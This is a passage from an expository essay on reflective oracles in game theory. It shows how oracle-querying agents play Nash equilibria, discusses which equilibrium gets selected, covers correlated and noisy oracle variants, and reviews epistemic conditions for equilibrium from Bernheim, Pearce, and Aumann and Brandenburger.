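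The difference between the payoffs lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving always gives a valid probability. The agent's program is A = O(E, 1/2). It queries the oracle on whether E outputs 1 with probability above one half, and takes the oracle's answer as its action. In the money example, suppose $20 has a payoff of 1 and $15 a payoff of 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent gets $20.

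Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that the agent always takes an action with the highest expected payoff if and only if the oracle is reflective on the query (E, 1/2). To prove it, let U₁ and U₀ be the expected payoffs of actions 1 and 0. C(1) and C(0) may involve chance, so *u*₁ and *u*₀ can vary from run to run, but E's overall probability of outputting 1 is (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2. If U₁ > U₀, this is above one half, so reflection requires the oracle to answer 1. If U₁ < U₀, it is below one half, so reflection requires the answer 0. The agent's action is the oracle's answer, so this is the same as requiring the agent to take the action with the higher expected payoff. If the expected payoffs are equal, both reflection and maximisation allow either action.

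The agent needs E because it can't always choose by computing both expected payoffs and taking the action with the larger one. A program can use a reflective oracle to compute each payoff as accurately as it likes, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that this method fails at ties, because no finite precision establishes that two numbers are equal. In Matching Pennies, both players face a tie at the only equilibrium. A program that calculated until one payoff was larger would never halt there. If it stopped at some fixed precision and showed heads by default, the other player could predict this and win. Asking the oracle directly avoids the problem, because the oracle may break the tie at random, with whatever probabilities make all its answers consistent.

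### Several agents in one world

Suppose the world program runs n agents, A₁ to Aₙ, and combines their actions into a result. Each agent has its own payoff table and its own causal model. Player 1's model C₁(*a*) replaces A₁ with *a* and still runs the other agents. From C₁ we get a machine E₁ and an agent A₁ = O(E₁, 1/2), as before, and likewise for the other players. If the world program only reports the list of actions, the payoff tables can represent any game with rational payoffs.

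With two players, these definitions are circular. A₁ contains the text of E₁, which runs A₂, which contains the text of E₂, which runs A₁. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that programs can refer to one another's text in this way. We still need to check whether these programs halt.

A₁ and A₂ both halt, because neither agent runs its own E. When player 1 acts, A₁ sends the text of E₁ to the oracle, receives one bit and stops. Even if we did run E₁, it would run A₂ only twice, once inside C₁(1) and once inside C₁(0), and each time A₂ would send a single query and stop. The circularity is in the oracle's probabilities, since the correct answer about E₁ depends on how the oracle answers about E₂, and vice versa. The existence theorem for reflective oracles guarantees that some set of probabilities satisfies all these requirements at once.

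By Theorem 4.1, the probabilities *s*₁ to *s*ₙ with which the agents choose action 1 form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on all the queries (E₁, 1/2) to (Eₙ, 1/2).

When C₁(*a*) runs the other agents, each chooses action 1 with its actual probability, and their choices are independent because separate calls to the oracle are independent. The expected payoff of C₁(*a*) is therefore player 1's average payoff from playing *a* against the others' mixed strategies. By Theorem 3.1, the oracle is reflective on (E₁, 1/2) exactly when A₁ gives positive probability only to actions that maximise this payoff, which is Nash's condition for a best response. The same argument applies to every player, so the oracle is reflective on all the players' queries exactly when every player's strategy is a best response, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

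The two hunters who assigned probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 to each other's hunting stag both maximised expected payoff, but they didn't play an equilibrium because their beliefs were wrong. The agents in Theorem 4.1 can't make this mistake, because each has a correct model of the game that includes the other agents' programs, and the oracle's answers about those programs are true. The theorem shows that agents can hold correct beliefs about others who hold correct beliefs about them, and that causal maximisers with such beliefs play an equilibrium. It doesn't derive the correct beliefs from rationality.

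### Matching Pennies

Let action 1 be heads and action 0 be tails, and let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads. Player 1 expects *q* from heads and 1 − *q* from tails, so E₁ outputs 1 with probability (*q* − (1 − *q*) + 1)/2, which simplifies to *q*. Player 1 is in effect asking whether player 2 shows heads more than half the time. Player 2 expects 1 − *p* from heads and *p* from tails, so E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − *p*.

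Suppose *q* is above one half. The oracle must then always answer 1 to player 1, so *p* is 1. That makes E₂ output 1 with probability 0, so the oracle must always answer 0 to player 2, and *q* is 0, which contradicts the assumption. The other cases fail as they did when we first worked out the game's equilibrium, so *p* and *q* are both one half. The probability in each query then equals its threshold, so the oracle may answer both queries with fair coin flips.

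Together, the two queries work like the liar machine, which outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer about it. Player 1 plays player 2's more likely move, and player 2 plays the opposite of player 1's more likely move, so any definite answer about either player's move implies the opposite answer.

This helps with Harsanyi's worry that a player in a mixed equilibrium has no reason to keep to the equilibrium proportions. The agents have no such reason either, but the oracle sets their proportions, since any *p* other than one half would change the correct answer to player 2's query. The oracle also supplies the randomness, because the agents' programs contain no coin flips.

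### The stag hunt

Action 1 is hunting stag and action 0 is hunting hare. If the other hunter hunts stag with probability *q*, hunting stag has an expected payoff of *q* and hunting hare has a payoff of 0.5, so E outputs 1 with probability (*q* + 0.5)/2.

| Probability that the other hunts stag | Probability that E outputs 1 | Oracle's answer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | stag |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 1 | stag |
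| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 | either |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | hare |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | hare |

Each row gives a correct response to the other hunter's probability of hunting stag, but that probability must come from the same oracle. If it is above one half, the first hunter is certain to hunt stag. The other hunter's E then outputs 1 with probability 0.75, so he is certain to hunt stag too, which rules out a value such as 0.8. Similarly, if the probability is below one half, both hunt hare. If one hunter's probability is exactly one half, the other's must be too, because any other value would make the first hunter certain to hunt stag or certain to hunt hare. The only consistent possibilities are therefore the game's three equilibria. Each equilibrium is produced by some reflective oracle, so which one the hunters play depends on their oracle.

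The world program can also include uncertainty about things other than players. Suppose there is only an 80 per cent chance that the forest contains a stag. Hunting stag is then worth 0.8*q*, and E outputs 1 with probability (0.8*q* + 0.5)/2, which reaches one half when *q* is 0.625. It is still an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, or for both to hunt hare, but in the mixed equilibrium each now hunts stag with probability 0.625. The construction needs no change, because E runs a world program with one more random step.

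### Why the agents defect in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the payoffs run from −8 to 0. Adding 8 to each and dividing by 8 puts them in the required range. A prisoner now gets 1 for confessing alone, 0.875 if both stay silent, 0.375 if both confess and 0 for staying silent alone.

Let action 1 be confessing. If the other prisoner is certain to stay silent, E outputs 1 with probability (1 − 0.875 + 1)/2, or about 0.56. If the other is certain to confess, the probability is (0.375 − 0 + 1)/2, or about 0.69. If the other might do either, the probability lies between these two numbers, so it is always above one half. Every reflective oracle therefore returns 1 to both prisoners, and both confess.

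The result is the same if the prisoners are exact copies who send the oracle the same query. The oracle gives both the same probability of confessing, so they always act alike. But the causal model overwrites only one prisoner's action and leaves the copy's program unchanged, so the agent compares its two actions as if the copy's behaviour were fixed. The theorem guarantees that these agents reach an equilibrium, even when, as here, another outcome would be better for both.

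### More than two actions

The oracle can give only two answers, so an agent with more than two actions has to compare them in pairs. It compares action 0 with action 1, then the winner with action 2, and so on until it has considered every action. Each pair has its own version of E, and an agent with *k* actions makes *k* − 1 queries. A tie does no harm, because the tied actions have the same expected payoff.

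Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and the opponent plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with probability 0.3 and scissors with probability 0.2. The expected payoff is then 0.45 for rock, 0.65 for paper and 0.4 for scissors. When the agent compares paper with rock, the machine that stands for paper outputs 1 with probability 0.6, which is above 0.5, so the agent prefers paper. When it compares scissors with paper, the machine for scissors outputs 1 with probability 0.375, which is below 0.5, so the agent still prefers paper.

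An opponent who is also such an agent would not keep showing rock half the time. As Demski and Garrabrant note, players of this game who can predict each other face a version of the liar paradox, which game theorists resolve by having each player show every action with probability one third. All three actions then have the same expected payoff. The oracle can produce these probabilities by, for example, choosing between rock and paper with a fair coin, then choosing scissors over the result one time in three. Rock and paper are then each chosen with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

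### Games with many moves

So far each player has acted once, without seeing what anyone else did. In a longer game, a strategy has to give probabilities for the player's next action after every possible history of her actions and observations. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to such games, including ones that never end. Players receive a reward between 0 and 1 in each round, and a discount factor gives later rewards less weight so that the total stays finite. The game can have almost any structure, as long as a probabilistic program can generate its chance events and rewards.

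The extension treats the game and the other players' strategies together as one player's environment. A program that has the code for the game and those strategies, along with access to the oracle, can estimate the environment's probabilities to any desired accuracy. It can then estimate the value of each of the player's actions, assuming she plays optimally afterwards. It only has to calculate a limited number of rounds ahead, because the discount factor puts a known cap on what all the remaining rounds could add. To choose between two actions after a given history, the program queries the oracle about a machine like E that compares these long-run values instead of single payoffs.

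This gives a procedure that takes every player's program and returns a program for one player's best response. But the other players' programs must be best responses too. In Theorem 19, Wyeth and colleagues therefore define each player's program as the result of applying the procedure to the whole list of programs, including itself. The recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist, and each step of running them halts. Each resulting strategy is optimal against the strategies the other players actually use, so together the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

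The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, meaning that the players' strategies are optimal after every history, including histories that never occur. Not every Nash equilibrium has this property. Suppose that in the stag hunt hunter 1 sets out first and hunter 2 sees which way he went. In one Nash equilibrium, hunter 2 plans to hunt hare whatever hunter 1 does, so hunter 1 hunts hare too. Neither gains by changing strategy alone. But if hunter 1 did go after the stag, hunter 2 would get 1 by joining him and only 0.5 by carrying out her plan.

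The agents of Theorem 19 cannot play this equilibrium, because hunter 2 makes a separate query for each history. If she has seen hunter 1 hunt stag, her machine compares a payoff of 1 for stag with 0.5 for hare and outputs 1 with probability 0.75, so she hunts stag. If she has seen him hunt hare, stag pays 0 and hare still pays 0.5, so her machine outputs 1 with probability 0.25 and she hunts hare. Hunter 1's environment contains this strategy, so stag is worth 1 to him and hare 0.5. Both therefore hunt stag under every reflective oracle, whereas hunters who choose simultaneously could reach any of three equilibria.

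### Players as ordinary parts of the world

Classical game theory specifies a full list of players for each game. Fallenstein and colleagues object that real-world players are physical things, no more fundamental than rocks or clouds, and they see their result as a foundation for game theory that doesn't give players special treatment. In the hunt where the stag may be absent, player 1 models the stag's presence and the other hunter's choice in the same way, as random steps in a program. She needs no list of players and no separate principle for predicting rational ones. If the other hunter were a simple device that went after stag on rainy days, the same agent would play a best response to the device.

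Demski and Garrabrant consider this progress. They think game theory's division of the world into agents and everything else is almost as bad as placing a single agent outside the world, and reflective oracles remove the division by treating every agent as a computation with access to an oracle. They also note a drawback, that the agents need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs.

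The agent does have a special place in its own model, because C(*a*) has a gap where its action goes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* criticises this feature of standard agents. It calls them decoupled because they may treat other agents as part of the world but keep their own policy outside it. The agents it proposes predict their own actions along with everything else, and end up reasoning evidentially. Fallenstein and colleagues' claim is therefore true of a player's opponents but only partly true of the player herself. That may be enough for a foundation of Nash equilibrium, because the definition of a best response also varies one player's action from outside while the others' strategies stay fixed.

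The assumption that everyone uses the same oracle is harder to defend. Fallenstein and colleagues secure it by supposing that the laws of nature can be computed by a machine with access to the agent's own oracle. Without the assumption, the theorem fails even in the stag hunt. Hunter 1 might consult a reflective oracle under which both hunt stag, while hunter 2 consults one under which both hunt hare. Each oracle is consistent with itself, but hunter 1 waits for a stag alone and gets nothing. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify the assumption for players in general. They suggest, more speculatively, that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

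## What decides which equilibrium is played?

Hunters who share a reflective oracle play one of the stag hunt's three equilibria, and their oracle determines which. The definition of a reflective oracle does not single out any of them. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for any Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

### Building an oracle for a chosen equilibrium

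The construction starts from the Nash equilibrium we want the agents to play, in which each player *i* chooses action 1 with probability *s*ᵢ. Each agent's action is the oracle's answer to one query, (Eᵢ, 1/2), so we enter *s*ᵢ in the oracle's table as the probability of answering 1 to that query. The extension theorem then supplies all the other entries.

We still have to check the entries we chose. The machines E₁ to Eₙ use only the oracle's answers about one another, so filling in the rest of the table cannot change what they do. The entries we chose form a Nash equilibrium, so they are correct by Theorem 4.1, and the whole table is therefore reflective.

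In the stag hunt we fix two entries, one for each hunter. If the other hunter hunts stag with probability *q*, a hunter's machine outputs 1 with probability (*q* + 0.5)/2.

| Entries for hunters 1 and 2 | Probability that E₁ and E₂ output 1 | Answers that reflection requires | Reflective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 1 and 1 | yes |
| 0 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 0 | yes |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | any | yes |
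| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.65 and 0.65 | 1 and 1 | no |
| 1 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0 and 1 | no |

The extension theorem also applies to the last two rows, where it gives an oracle that is right about everything except the hunters' two queries. In the first three rows the answers to those queries are right too, and the oracle's other answers are consistent with them. For example, suppose a machine runs both hunters and outputs 1 if they catch a stag. It outputs 1 with probability 1 in the first row, 0 in the second and 0.25 in the third, so the third oracle must answer 1 when asked whether this probability exceeds 0.2 and 0 when asked whether it exceeds 0.3.

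An agent with more than two actions sends several queries, and the answers can be set to produce any mixture of the actions that are tied for best. This works because each comparison has its own query. The forum post *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* gives an example of a program for which it would fail. Player A tosses a fair coin, and player B asks the oracle whether A's probability of heads is above one half. Because it is exactly one half, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability *a*. If the answer is 0, B makes move 3. If it is 1, B sends the same query again and makes move 1 if the second answer is 1 and move 2 if it is 0. An oracle that always answers 1 leads to move 1 every time, and one that answers with a fair coin leads to the three moves with probabilities of 25, 25 and 50 per cent. The average of these two results is 62.5, 12.5 and 25 per cent,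 and no oracle produces it. Move 1 comes up 62.5 per cent of the time only if *a* is about 0.79, and move 2 then comes up 16.6 per cent of the time. If an equilibrium required B to play that average, we could not obtain it by choosing the oracle.

### When the payoffs depend on the oracle

The construction assumes that we know the game's equilibria before we choose the oracle. Theorem 4.1 is more general because it allows the world program to consult the oracle while computing the result of the players' actions, in which case the payoffs depend on the oracle.

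Suppose the forest contains a stag only if the oracle answers 1 to the query about the copying machine, which outputs whatever the oracle answers about it. To make both hunters hunt stag, we fix their two entries at 1 and use the extension theorem to fill in the other entries. The extension may set the copying machine's answer to 0, which is one of that machine's three consistent answers. There is then no stag, each hunter's machine outputs 1 with probability 0.25, and the entries we fixed are false. We can prevent this by also fixing the copying machine's answer at 1.

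Sometimes no reflective oracle leads the players to a particular equilibrium. Suppose a gamekeeper asks the oracle whether hunter 1 will hunt stag with probability above one half, and removes the stag if the answer is 1. Then no reflective oracle makes both hunters hunt stag, because if it correctly predicted that they would, the gamekeeper would remove the stag and they would have no reason to hunt it. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this problem by having the world program report only the players' actions, so that the payoffs come from fixed tables.

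### Many oracles for each equilibrium

Another forum post, *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles*, summarises the theory by saying that reflective oracles correspond to Nash equilibria. The correspondence is loose, because each reflective oracle produces exactly one equilibrium of a given game, but each equilibrium comes from infinitely many oracles. Fallenstein made this point in a comment under the 2014 post, noting that a reflective assignment contains information about many things besides the game in question.

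The copying machine, one of those other things, has three consistent answers, none of which affects the hunters in the ordinary stag hunt. The machine and the hunters together therefore have nine consistent combinations, three for each equilibrium. A machine that never halts adds a continuum of possibilities, because the oracle can treat it as outputting 1 with any probability.

An oracle also answers queries about other games. A second pair of hunters in the next valley may face exactly the same payoffs, but if their machines have different program text, they send different queries. The same oracle can therefore make the first pair hunt stag and the second pair hunt hare. Even adding an idle step to a program creates a new query with its own entry. A game's payoffs alone therefore don't determine which equilibrium a reflective oracle returns. Fallenstein was reluctant to call reflective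 assignments methods of equilibrium selection for a related reason. Two methods that select the same equilibrium give the same assignment, so the assignment shows which equilibrium was selected but not why.

The oracle has less freedom to choose an equilibrium when two players send it the same query. Suppose two players meet at a narrow doorway, and each gets 1 if one goes through while the other waits, and 0 otherwise. The game has two equilibria in which one player goes and the other waits, and a third in which each goes with probability 1/2. If the players are exact copies that send the same query, they must have the same probability of going, so only the third equilibrium is possible.

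No method of choosing an equilibrium can vary smoothly with the payoffs in every game. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* states this in general terms, and the stag hunt shows why. Let hare be worth *h* instead of 0.5. If *h* is below 0, so that hunting hare is a net loss, the only equilibrium is for both to hunt stag. If *h* is above 1, the only equilibrium is for both to hunt hare. In between, both are equilibria, along with a mixed one in which each hunts stag with probability *h*. As *h* rises from below 0 to above 1, any method has to switch from stag to hare, and at some point a tiny change in *h* must abruptly change what the hunters do.

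### Outsourcing the choice

A reader of the 2014 post asked whether bargaining problems such as the ultimatum game would be left to the oracle. Fallenstein agreed that the choice of equilibrium "gets outsourced to the oracle".

How much the oracle determines depends on the game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of ten coins, and the other accepts it or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. If the responder sends a separate query for each possible offer, she accepts any offer of at least one coin, because one coin is better than none. The oracle affects her choice only when she is offered nothing, because she then gets nothing whether she accepts or rejects. The proposer therefore offers one coin or none, depending on how likely the oracle makes her to accept nothing. If instead the two players write down their demands at the same time, and each gets what they asked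 for if the demands add up to ten or less, every division of exactly ten coins is an equilibrium, and the oracle determines which one is played.

This does not explain how players select an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues accurately describe a reflective oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know, but the word "selects" may suggest that the theory includes such an explanation. Existence proofs show that suitable oracles exist, and the extension theorem shows that there is one for every equilibrium, including those that are worse for everybody. If the hunters' oracle makes them hunt hare, each can work out that both would do better hunting stag, but still hunts hare because that is the best response to what the other will do.

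So the problem of choosing an equilibrium mostly becomes one of choosing an oracle. The theory explains how the players' predictions of one another can all be true at once, but not why they hold one set of true predictions rather than another. Similarly, drivers who know that everyone else keeps left have a good reason to keep left, but they would have an equally good reason to keep right if everyone else did. Something else has to determine which equilibrium is played, such as the beliefs players hold when they begin to deliberate, or a restriction on which oracles are allowed, as in the cooperative oracles that Garrabrant and others proposed as a refinement.

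Moving the problem to the oracle still helps somewhat. Before, we had to explain how two hunters each arrived at an equilibrium, and at the same one. Now we only have to explain why they share an oracle with particular answers. Their coordination would follow from that, but it is difficult to explain.

### When the players have different oracles

When hunter 1 waits for a stag alone because hunter 2 has a different oracle, hunter 1's oracle has still answered his question correctly. He asked about E₁, which runs hunter 2's program with hunter 1's oracle, but the real hunter 2 consults a different one.

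In Matching Pennies, two players with different oracles still play the equilibrium, because the game has only one and every reflective oracle makes each player choose heads or tails with equal probability. Different oracles are also harmless in the prisoner's dilemma, where every reflective oracle makes both prisoners confess. The assumption of a shared oracle therefore matters only when a game has several equilibria, which is also when we need to explain which one is played.

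Two oracles would be enough if each answered correctly about machines that call the other. Hunter 1's oracle would then predict what hunter 2 really does, and the hunters would again play an equilibrium. But the two oracles' answers would have to be as consistent with each other as a single oracle's answers are, so the assumption would be no weaker. Wyeth and colleagues face this problem when players have different sets of actions. They avoid having to make separate oracles consistent by using one oracle that keeps track of which set of actions each machine is choosing from. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* changes much about how agents model themselves, but its agents also query one common oracle.

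Wyeth and colleagues partly justify using a reflective oracle to model human players. People have limited computing power and should expect others to be roughly as limited, so two people reasoning about each other's reasoning must stop at some point. A reflective oracle is one possible model of how this regress ends. The argument does not explain why the regress should end in the same way for everyone, an assumption Wyeth and colleagues call critical.

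They are most comfortable with the assumption when an agent is predicting itself. An agent uncertain about its own later choices needs beliefs about those choices and about its environment, and it is sensible to take both from one oracle, which no other agent has to share. They expect their results on learning to hold even if the real environment contains no oracle, as long as a machine with the oracle could generate that environment.

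The more speculative cases, a common culture and the parts of a single mind, do involve several players. Culture is a plausible explanation for familiar games, since people who grew up in the same place may well expect each other to hunt the stag. But a shared oracle requires agreement about every game that a program can describe, and custom gives no guidance about most games that nobody in the culture has played. Parts of one mind are a better candidate, because whatever built them could have given them the same source of predictions.

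### When a player is indifferent

The oracle may answer a query at its threshold with any probability, but usually only one probability is consistent with the other players' queries, as in Matching Pennies. To see where this probability comes from, suppose a hare is worth 0.3 to hunter 1 and 0.6 to hunter 2, while a stag is still worth 1 to each. Hunter 1 is indifferent when hunter 2 hunts stag with probability 0.3, and hunter 2 is indifferent when hunter 1 hunts stag with probability 0.6. In the mixed equilibrium, hunter 1 therefore hunts stag with probability 0.6, which depends only on hunter 2's payoffs.

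Now suppose the oracle answers 1 to hunter 1's query with probability 0.7 and to hunter 2's with probability 0.3, so the hunters hunt stag with those probabilities. Hunter 1 is indifferent, because both of his actions are worth 0.3. But stag is now worth 0.7 to hunter 2 and hare only 0.6, so E₂ outputs 1 with probability 0.55 and the oracle should always answer 1 to hunter 2's query. This oracle is reflective on hunter 1's query but not on hunter 2's, and the hunters' strategies are not an equilibrium.

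If nobody is reacting to an indifferent player, the oracle can assign any probabilities to that player's options. For example, a hunter with the original payoffs might be paired with a mechanical device that hunts stag half the time whatever he does. Any probability of hunting stag is then a best response for him, and each one comes from some reflective oracle.

### When the oracle's answers are correlated

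Theorem 4.1 also requires separate calls to the oracle to be independent. At a workshop at Stanford in May 2015, Jessica Taylor and five others considered what happens without this condition. In this version, a probability distribution over complete lists of fixed answers replaces the table of probabilities. One list is drawn at random before the game, and every call reads its answer from that list. The reflection conditions stay almost the same. If a machine outputs 1 with probability above the threshold, averaged over the draws, then every list that can be drawn must contain the answer 1 for that query, and similarly for 0.

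The agents then play what the group called a joint Nash equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which every action a player sometimes takes is a best response to the distribution of the other players' actions. Each player accounts for correlations among the others' actions but ignores any correlation between their actions and her own, as causal decision theory requires.

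With two players, the probabilities of each player's actions still form a Nash equilibrium, but the actions may be correlated in any way. In Matching Pennies, each player must show heads half the time, but the lists could make the coins always match, so that player 1 wins every time. Player 2's query would still be exactly at its threshold, because it compares heads and tails against an opponent who shows each half the time. In the stag hunt, two hunters who each choose stag half the time expect 0.5 if their choices are independent, 0.75 if they always choose alike, and 0.25 if they always choose differently. All of these cases are joint Nash equilibria.

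With three players, even each player's separate probabilities may not belong to any Nash equilibrium. Suppose players 2 and 3 play Matching Pennies, while player 1 can take a safe payoff of 0.7 or bet that their coins will match, which gives a payoff of 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. In a Nash equilibrium the coins are independent, so the bet is worth 0.5 and player 1 takes the safe option. If the oracle's answers make the coins match every time, the bet is worth 1 and player 1 takes it.

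*A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* changes the question so that a player does take account of what her own answer reveals. An answer counts as correct if it is true of the distribution conditional on that answer having been given. The post considers a finite set of machines that are sure to halt. It bars any query that depends on the oracle's answer to that same query, which keeps out the liar machine. It proves that suitable distributions exist and that in games they correspond exactly to correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution known to all the players, then privately recommends to each player her own action, and no player can gain by disobeying.

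This rules out the arrangement in which the pennies always match. When player 2 is told to show heads, he can infer that player 1 is showing heads too, and he would rather show tails. It also rules out the arrangement in which the hunters always choose differently, since a hunter who is told to hunt stag can infer that he will be alone. It allows the one in which the hunters always choose alike. A hunter who is told to hunt stag knows that the other will too, and one who is told to hunt hare knows that he would have no help with a stag.

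Correlation also removes the need for sudden jumps between separate oracles, because any mixture of two of these distributions still satisfies the conditions. For example, both hunters could hunt stag in 80 per cent of draws and hare in the rest. With independent calls, the corresponding average, which has 0.8 in each hunter's entry, is not reflective.

### When the oracle is noisy

Participants at the same workshop considered using noise to narrow the choice of equilibrium. They adapted an idea from the economist Reinhard Selten, who proposed discarding equilibria that depend on nobody ever making a mistake. In a perturbed version of a game, every player must take every action with at least some small probability. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of perturbed games as that probability shrinks to zero. For oracles, we add a little noise to each call,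 find an oracle that is reflective about the noisy programs, and let the noise shrink. The limit is a trembling-hand reflective oracle.

Suppose the forest has no hares, so hunting hare is worth 0. If the other hunter hunts stag with probability *q*, a hunter's machine outputs 1 with probability (*q* + 1)/2. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to stag alone would still get 0. When both hunt hare, *q* = 0, so the machines output 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle may answer 0 every time.

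Suppose each call returns the opposite of the oracle's answer one time in a hundred. If the oracle always answers 0, each hunter still hunts stag with probability 0.01, and the machines output 1 with probability 0.505. That is above the threshold, so the oracle should have answered 1. The same is true for any amount of noise, so the equilibrium in which both hunt hare disappears. If the oracle always answers 1, the machines output 1 with probability 0.995, so the answer is correct. As the noise shrinks, only the oracles that make both hunters hunt stag remain.

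Hunting hare in this forest is weakly dominated, meaning it is never better than hunting stag and sometimes worse. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) proves more generally that, in games with a mediator who can make mistakes, the resulting equilibria never give positive probability to a weakly dominated strategy. Because the mistakes are the mediator's, as they are the oracle's here, all the players have the same beliefs about how mistakes arise.

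Noise does not determine which equilibrium is played in the original stag hunt, where a hare is worth 0.5, because all three equilibria survive it. If the oracle always answers 0 and one call in a hundred goes wrong, the machines output 1 with probability 0.255, and 0 is still the right answer, so both hunting hare remains an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to both hunting stag. The mixed equilibrium survives because occasionally reversing the result of a fair coin leaves it fair.

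## Can belief and deliberation lead to equilibrium without an oracle?

Game theorists and philosophers tried to derive equilibrium from players' beliefs long before anyone proposed a reflective oracle. Some asked what players would have to know about one another for their choices to form an equilibrium. Others described deliberation in which players start with tentative beliefs and correct them until the beliefs stop changing.

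### What follows from common knowledge of rationality

Something is common knowledge if all the players know it, all know that they all know it, and so on. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out what follows if the payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge and the players know nothing else about one another. A rational player chooses a best response to some belief about what the others will do. Because she knows they are rational too, her belief can give positive probability only to actions that are best responses to some belief of theirs, and those beliefs must meet the same condition. The actions that satisfy this condition at every level of reasoning are the rationalizable ones mentioned earlier.

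In a two-player game, we can find the actions consistent with common knowledge of rationality by deletion. We remove every action that does worse than some other strategy, whatever the opponent does, then repeat this in the smaller game until there is nothing left to remove. Suppose a hare is worth 1.2 to hunter 2 and still 0.5 to hunter 1. Hunter 2 hunts hare whatever she expects hunter 1 to do. Hunter 1 can work this out, so he hunts hare too, and common knowledge of rationality has led them to the game's only equilibrium.

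In the original stag hunt and in Matching Pennies, no strategy is eliminated. In Matching Pennies, for example, player 1 can show heads because he expects player 2 to show heads. He can explain her choice by supposing that she expects tails from him. She would expect that if she thinks he expects tails from her, because she thinks he thinks she expects heads from him. This returns the chain to player 1 showing heads, so the reasoning can repeat forever without contradiction.

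Bernheim gives an example in which the players might do better by missing the equilibrium. Each player has four strategies, and in the only equilibrium both choose their second, for a payoff of 3 each. Their first and third strategies support one another in a cycle like the one in Matching Pennies. If the players stick to those and are equally good at outguessing each other, they can expect 3.5 each. The fourth strategies are not rationalizable, because he would choose his only if he thought she might choose hers, and no belief about him could justify her choosing it.

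Bernheim concludes that equilibrium depends on restrictions on the players' expectations that may be plausible in one game but not in another. If the players have agreed on an equilibrium beforehand, each has good reason to expect the other to keep to it. Custom can also support such expectations. In an example that Bernheim takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, two people must meet in New York without having named a place. Two natives go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists go to the Empire State Building. But if a native has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, there is no obvious place to go.

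### What the players must know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, looked for the weakest knowledge that guarantees an equilibrium. They first observe that if every player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then each is choosing a best response to the others' actual choices, so those choices form a Nash equilibrium by definition. This result doesn't require any player to know that the others are rational.

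Most of the paper concerns players who don't know what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger assume that every player takes a definite action, and they treat a mixed strategy as a description of someone else's uncertainty about it. They call a player's probabilities for the others' actions her conjecture. Their theorem for two players requires three things:

- Both players know both payoff functions.
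- Both know that both are rational.
- Both know both conjectures.

The two conjectures then form a Nash equilibrium. "Know" here means "assign probability 1 to".

The two hunters from the start of this discussion show how the proof works. Hunter 1 thought that hunter 2 would hunt stag with probability 0.8, and she thought he would do so with probability 0.3. If he knows her conjecture and payoffs, and knows that she is rational, he can infer that she will hunt hare, so he cannot keep assigning 0.8 to stag. In general, a player who knows these things gives positive probability only to actions that are best responses to the other player's conjecture. If both hunters know these things about each other, they must therefore both assign stag a probability of 1, both 0 or both one half.

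Many economists, including Aumann and Brandenburger, had earlier tied equilibrium to common knowledge. This theorem requires only one level of knowledge, since neither player has to know that the other knows her conjecture. But the equilibrium is in the players' beliefs, and their actions may not form one. If each hunter assigns probability one half to the other hunting stag, both are indifferent, and one may hunt stag while the other hunts hare.

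With three or more players, two of them might disagree about a third, so the conditions have to be stronger. Everyone must still know the payoffs and know that everyone is rational, but now the conjectures must be common knowledge and the players must have a common prior, which means that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. The prior must also give this situation a positive probability. Then, for each player, all the others have the same conjecture about what that player will do, and these conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

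A game like the earlier one with a bet on matching coins shows why the common prior is needed. Rowena and Colin play Matching Pennies while Matt chooses between a safe payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if their coins match and nothing if they differ. In equilibrium the bet is worth only 1.5, so Matt declines it. But if Matt thinks each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails and still puts the probability of a match at three quarters, he values the bet at 2.25 and takes it. Rowena and Colin each think the other's coin is fair, and both expect Matt to bet. All of this can be common knowledge, everyone can be rational, and any two players can agree about the third, yet the conjectures are not an equilibrium. Rowena and Colin treat the coins as independent and Matt doesn't, and because everyone's conjectures are common knowledge, a difference in information can't explain the disagreement.

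In another version, the players do have a common prior, and everyone knows everyone's conjecture, but the conjectures are not common knowledge. Matt has learned that either the others are in one situation and their coins match, or they are in another and their coins differ. The first is three times as likely, so he again assigns probability three quarters to a match and takes the bet. Rowena and Colin know which situation they are in, but they learn nothing from this about each other's coin. Aumann and Brandenburger show that adding any finite number of levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" does not guarantee equilibrium.

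The best example Aumann and Brandenburger give of how one person could know another's conjecture is a woman buying a car. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she has seen the same statistics, so she knows what he expects of her. Aumann and Brandenburger don't put much weight on this example. They add that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so players may also reach an equilibrium by accident, without knowing much.

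### What a shared oracle supplies

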